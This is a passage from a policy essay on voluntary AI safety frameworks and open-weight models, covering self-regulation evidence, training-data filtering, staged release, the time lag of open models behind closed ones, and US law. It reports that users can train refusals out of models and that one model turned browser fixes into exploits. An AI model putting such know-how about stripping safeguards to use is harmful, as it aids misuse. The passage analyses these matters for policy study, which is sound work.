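Dirty firms may have joined because they had the most to fix, which could make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and still estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership reduced accidents by about two thirds. The most likely explanation is that an accident can kill a firm's own workers and close its plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

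If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary frameworks will do more to prevent failures that hurt the developer, such as an embarrassing chatbot or a stolen model, than harm to strangers that nobody can trace to a particular model. Much of the harm from open weights is of the latter kind. The comparison has limits, since a few AI companies get far more public attention than hundreds of chemical firms did.

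King and Lenox could test the programme only because US law required factories to report their toxic releases every year. There is no public record of the harm each AI model causes, so researchers can grade the frameworks but can't yet tell whether companies with better ones cause less harm.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Many open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests from AISI's testers, but the refusals barely slowed them down.

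Users can usually train refusals away, so removing dangerous knowledge from the training data is a more durable approach. In their review of 16 open technical problems, Casper and colleagues explain that models pick up most of their core knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, and that developers find it hard to remove that knowledge afterwards.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text related to biological threats before training models from scratch. The filtered models resisted later attempts to teach them the subject much longer than models whose safeguards were added after training, with no noticeable loss in unrelated abilities. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, and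 might find that information itself if connected to a search engine.

Filtering training data works better in some cases than in others. A different team tried it on OpenAI's gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can build a lasting safeguard if it removes a whole field of science, but not if it removes only a narrow topic. Filtering also doesn't durably change a model's habits, such as rudeness or refusing harmful requests. Hacking knowledge is especially difficult to filter out because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it.

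Developers can also release a model in stages, offering it as a hosted service first and watching for misuse before they publish the weights. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Twelve days is enough to notice some problems, but the schedule would help only if Moonshot were willing to delay the weights when it found a problem.

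These methods ask nothing of the user, but they still depend on each developer of a capable model choosing to use them.

### When one defector is enough

A standard with gaps can still reduce harms such as fake sexual images, roughly in proportion to its coverage. But a single model without safeguards might be enough to help someone make a weapon, so the number of capable developers matters too. Suppose ten developers can build a model that would help an amateur cause an epidemic, and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping that ability from people who would misuse it. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. With 30 such developers it falls to about 21 percent, even though the standard covers 95 percent of developers on average in both cases.

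The numbers are invented, and real developers' failures wouldn't be independent, because developers copy one another's methods and face the same competitors. But more developers do tend to reach a given level of ability as it becomes cheaper.

Cyberattacks fall in between. One downloadable model can serve every criminal who wants it, so a single defector matters a lot. But each attack still takes work, and defenders can fix the flaws that the model would find, so the damage depends partly on how many they have fixed before the model appears.

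### How far open-weight models trail

If only the leading closed models follow a safety standard, the standard keeps a given ability under control only until open-weight models catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, and the count rises daily until a better open-weight model comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

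The real lead of closed models over open-weight ones may be longer. Raschka acknowledges that companies can have stronger models they haven't released. Open-weight models also seem to do better on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* put their lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the gap in cybersecurity. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the underlying scores. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some scores are based on only a few tests.

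AISI's own tests gave a similar result. In July it estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held since. On three simulated networks, Kimi matched a model that Anthropic had released in June, so the hacking ability available to anyone with enough hardware had risen a good deal.

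### What a few months are worth

If every leading closed developer guarded its models perfectly and no open-weight developer did, the standard would always cover the most dangerous abilities that exist, but each one for only about half a year. After that, a criminal could download an open-weight substitute. For harms that a single defector can cause, the standard would therefore only delay the danger.

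A delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones can still matter a lot. AISI calls this delay "preparation time" because defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. For example, if a bank fixes a flaw in June, attackers can't exploit it when an open-weight model becomes able to find it in October.

Security fixes also have to reach users in time. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after developers published the fixes but before users received them. This worked for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Six months' warning about a model's abilities won't close this kind of gap unless software makers use the time to deliver fixes faster.

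Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, doubted that the delay had mattered so much. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in April because of its hacking ability. In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been released with open weights. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert (2026) largely kept to the original view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but was more worried and warned of a turbulent and expensive period for software.

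Lambert's evidence counts against the more extreme predictions. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened in April, because defenders had months to prepare before GLM-5.3 appeared. A calm autumn could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay worked.

Preparation time helps less when defences are slow to build. A software company can send out a fix in days, while a country may need years to improve its disease surveillance and expand vaccine production. A lead of three to seven months would do little to protect people from an engineered disease, so keeping the knowledge needed to make one out of open-weight models matters more than it does for software threats.

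### From promises to law

Some of the Seoul promises are now legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

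These laws supply the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked, and the Illinois audits supply the inspections. But SB 53 lets each developer write its own thresholds. A company with a vague framework may comply more easily than one with specific commitments, which gives companies another reason to weaken their pledges.

The laws could also miss important open-weight developers. The main duties in California and New York apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and reported that the company's 2025 revenue was $105 million. If Z.ai's revenue keeps doubling every year, as it has since 2022, it won't pass $500 million until 2028. Alibaba and Amazon are far above the threshold, so the gap affects young companies rather than all open-weight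 developers.

The federal government has moved faster and less predictably. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and specified that it imposed no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), and launched the model publicly on 9 July.

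Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice, which seems right for the leading American companies. A developer that has watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days has little reason to skip a voluntary test. Outsiders can't judge how good the tests are, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

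Officials could reverse the decision about Anthropic's models because the company ran them on servers it controlled. With an open-weight model, they would have to find the problem before release, so early access matters even more for a model like Amazon's Ergo. A developer in Beijing can publish its model's weights without asking the US government. US officials could try to stop American cloud companies from hosting such a model. That would keep many businesses from using it, but people who had already downloaded it would still have it.
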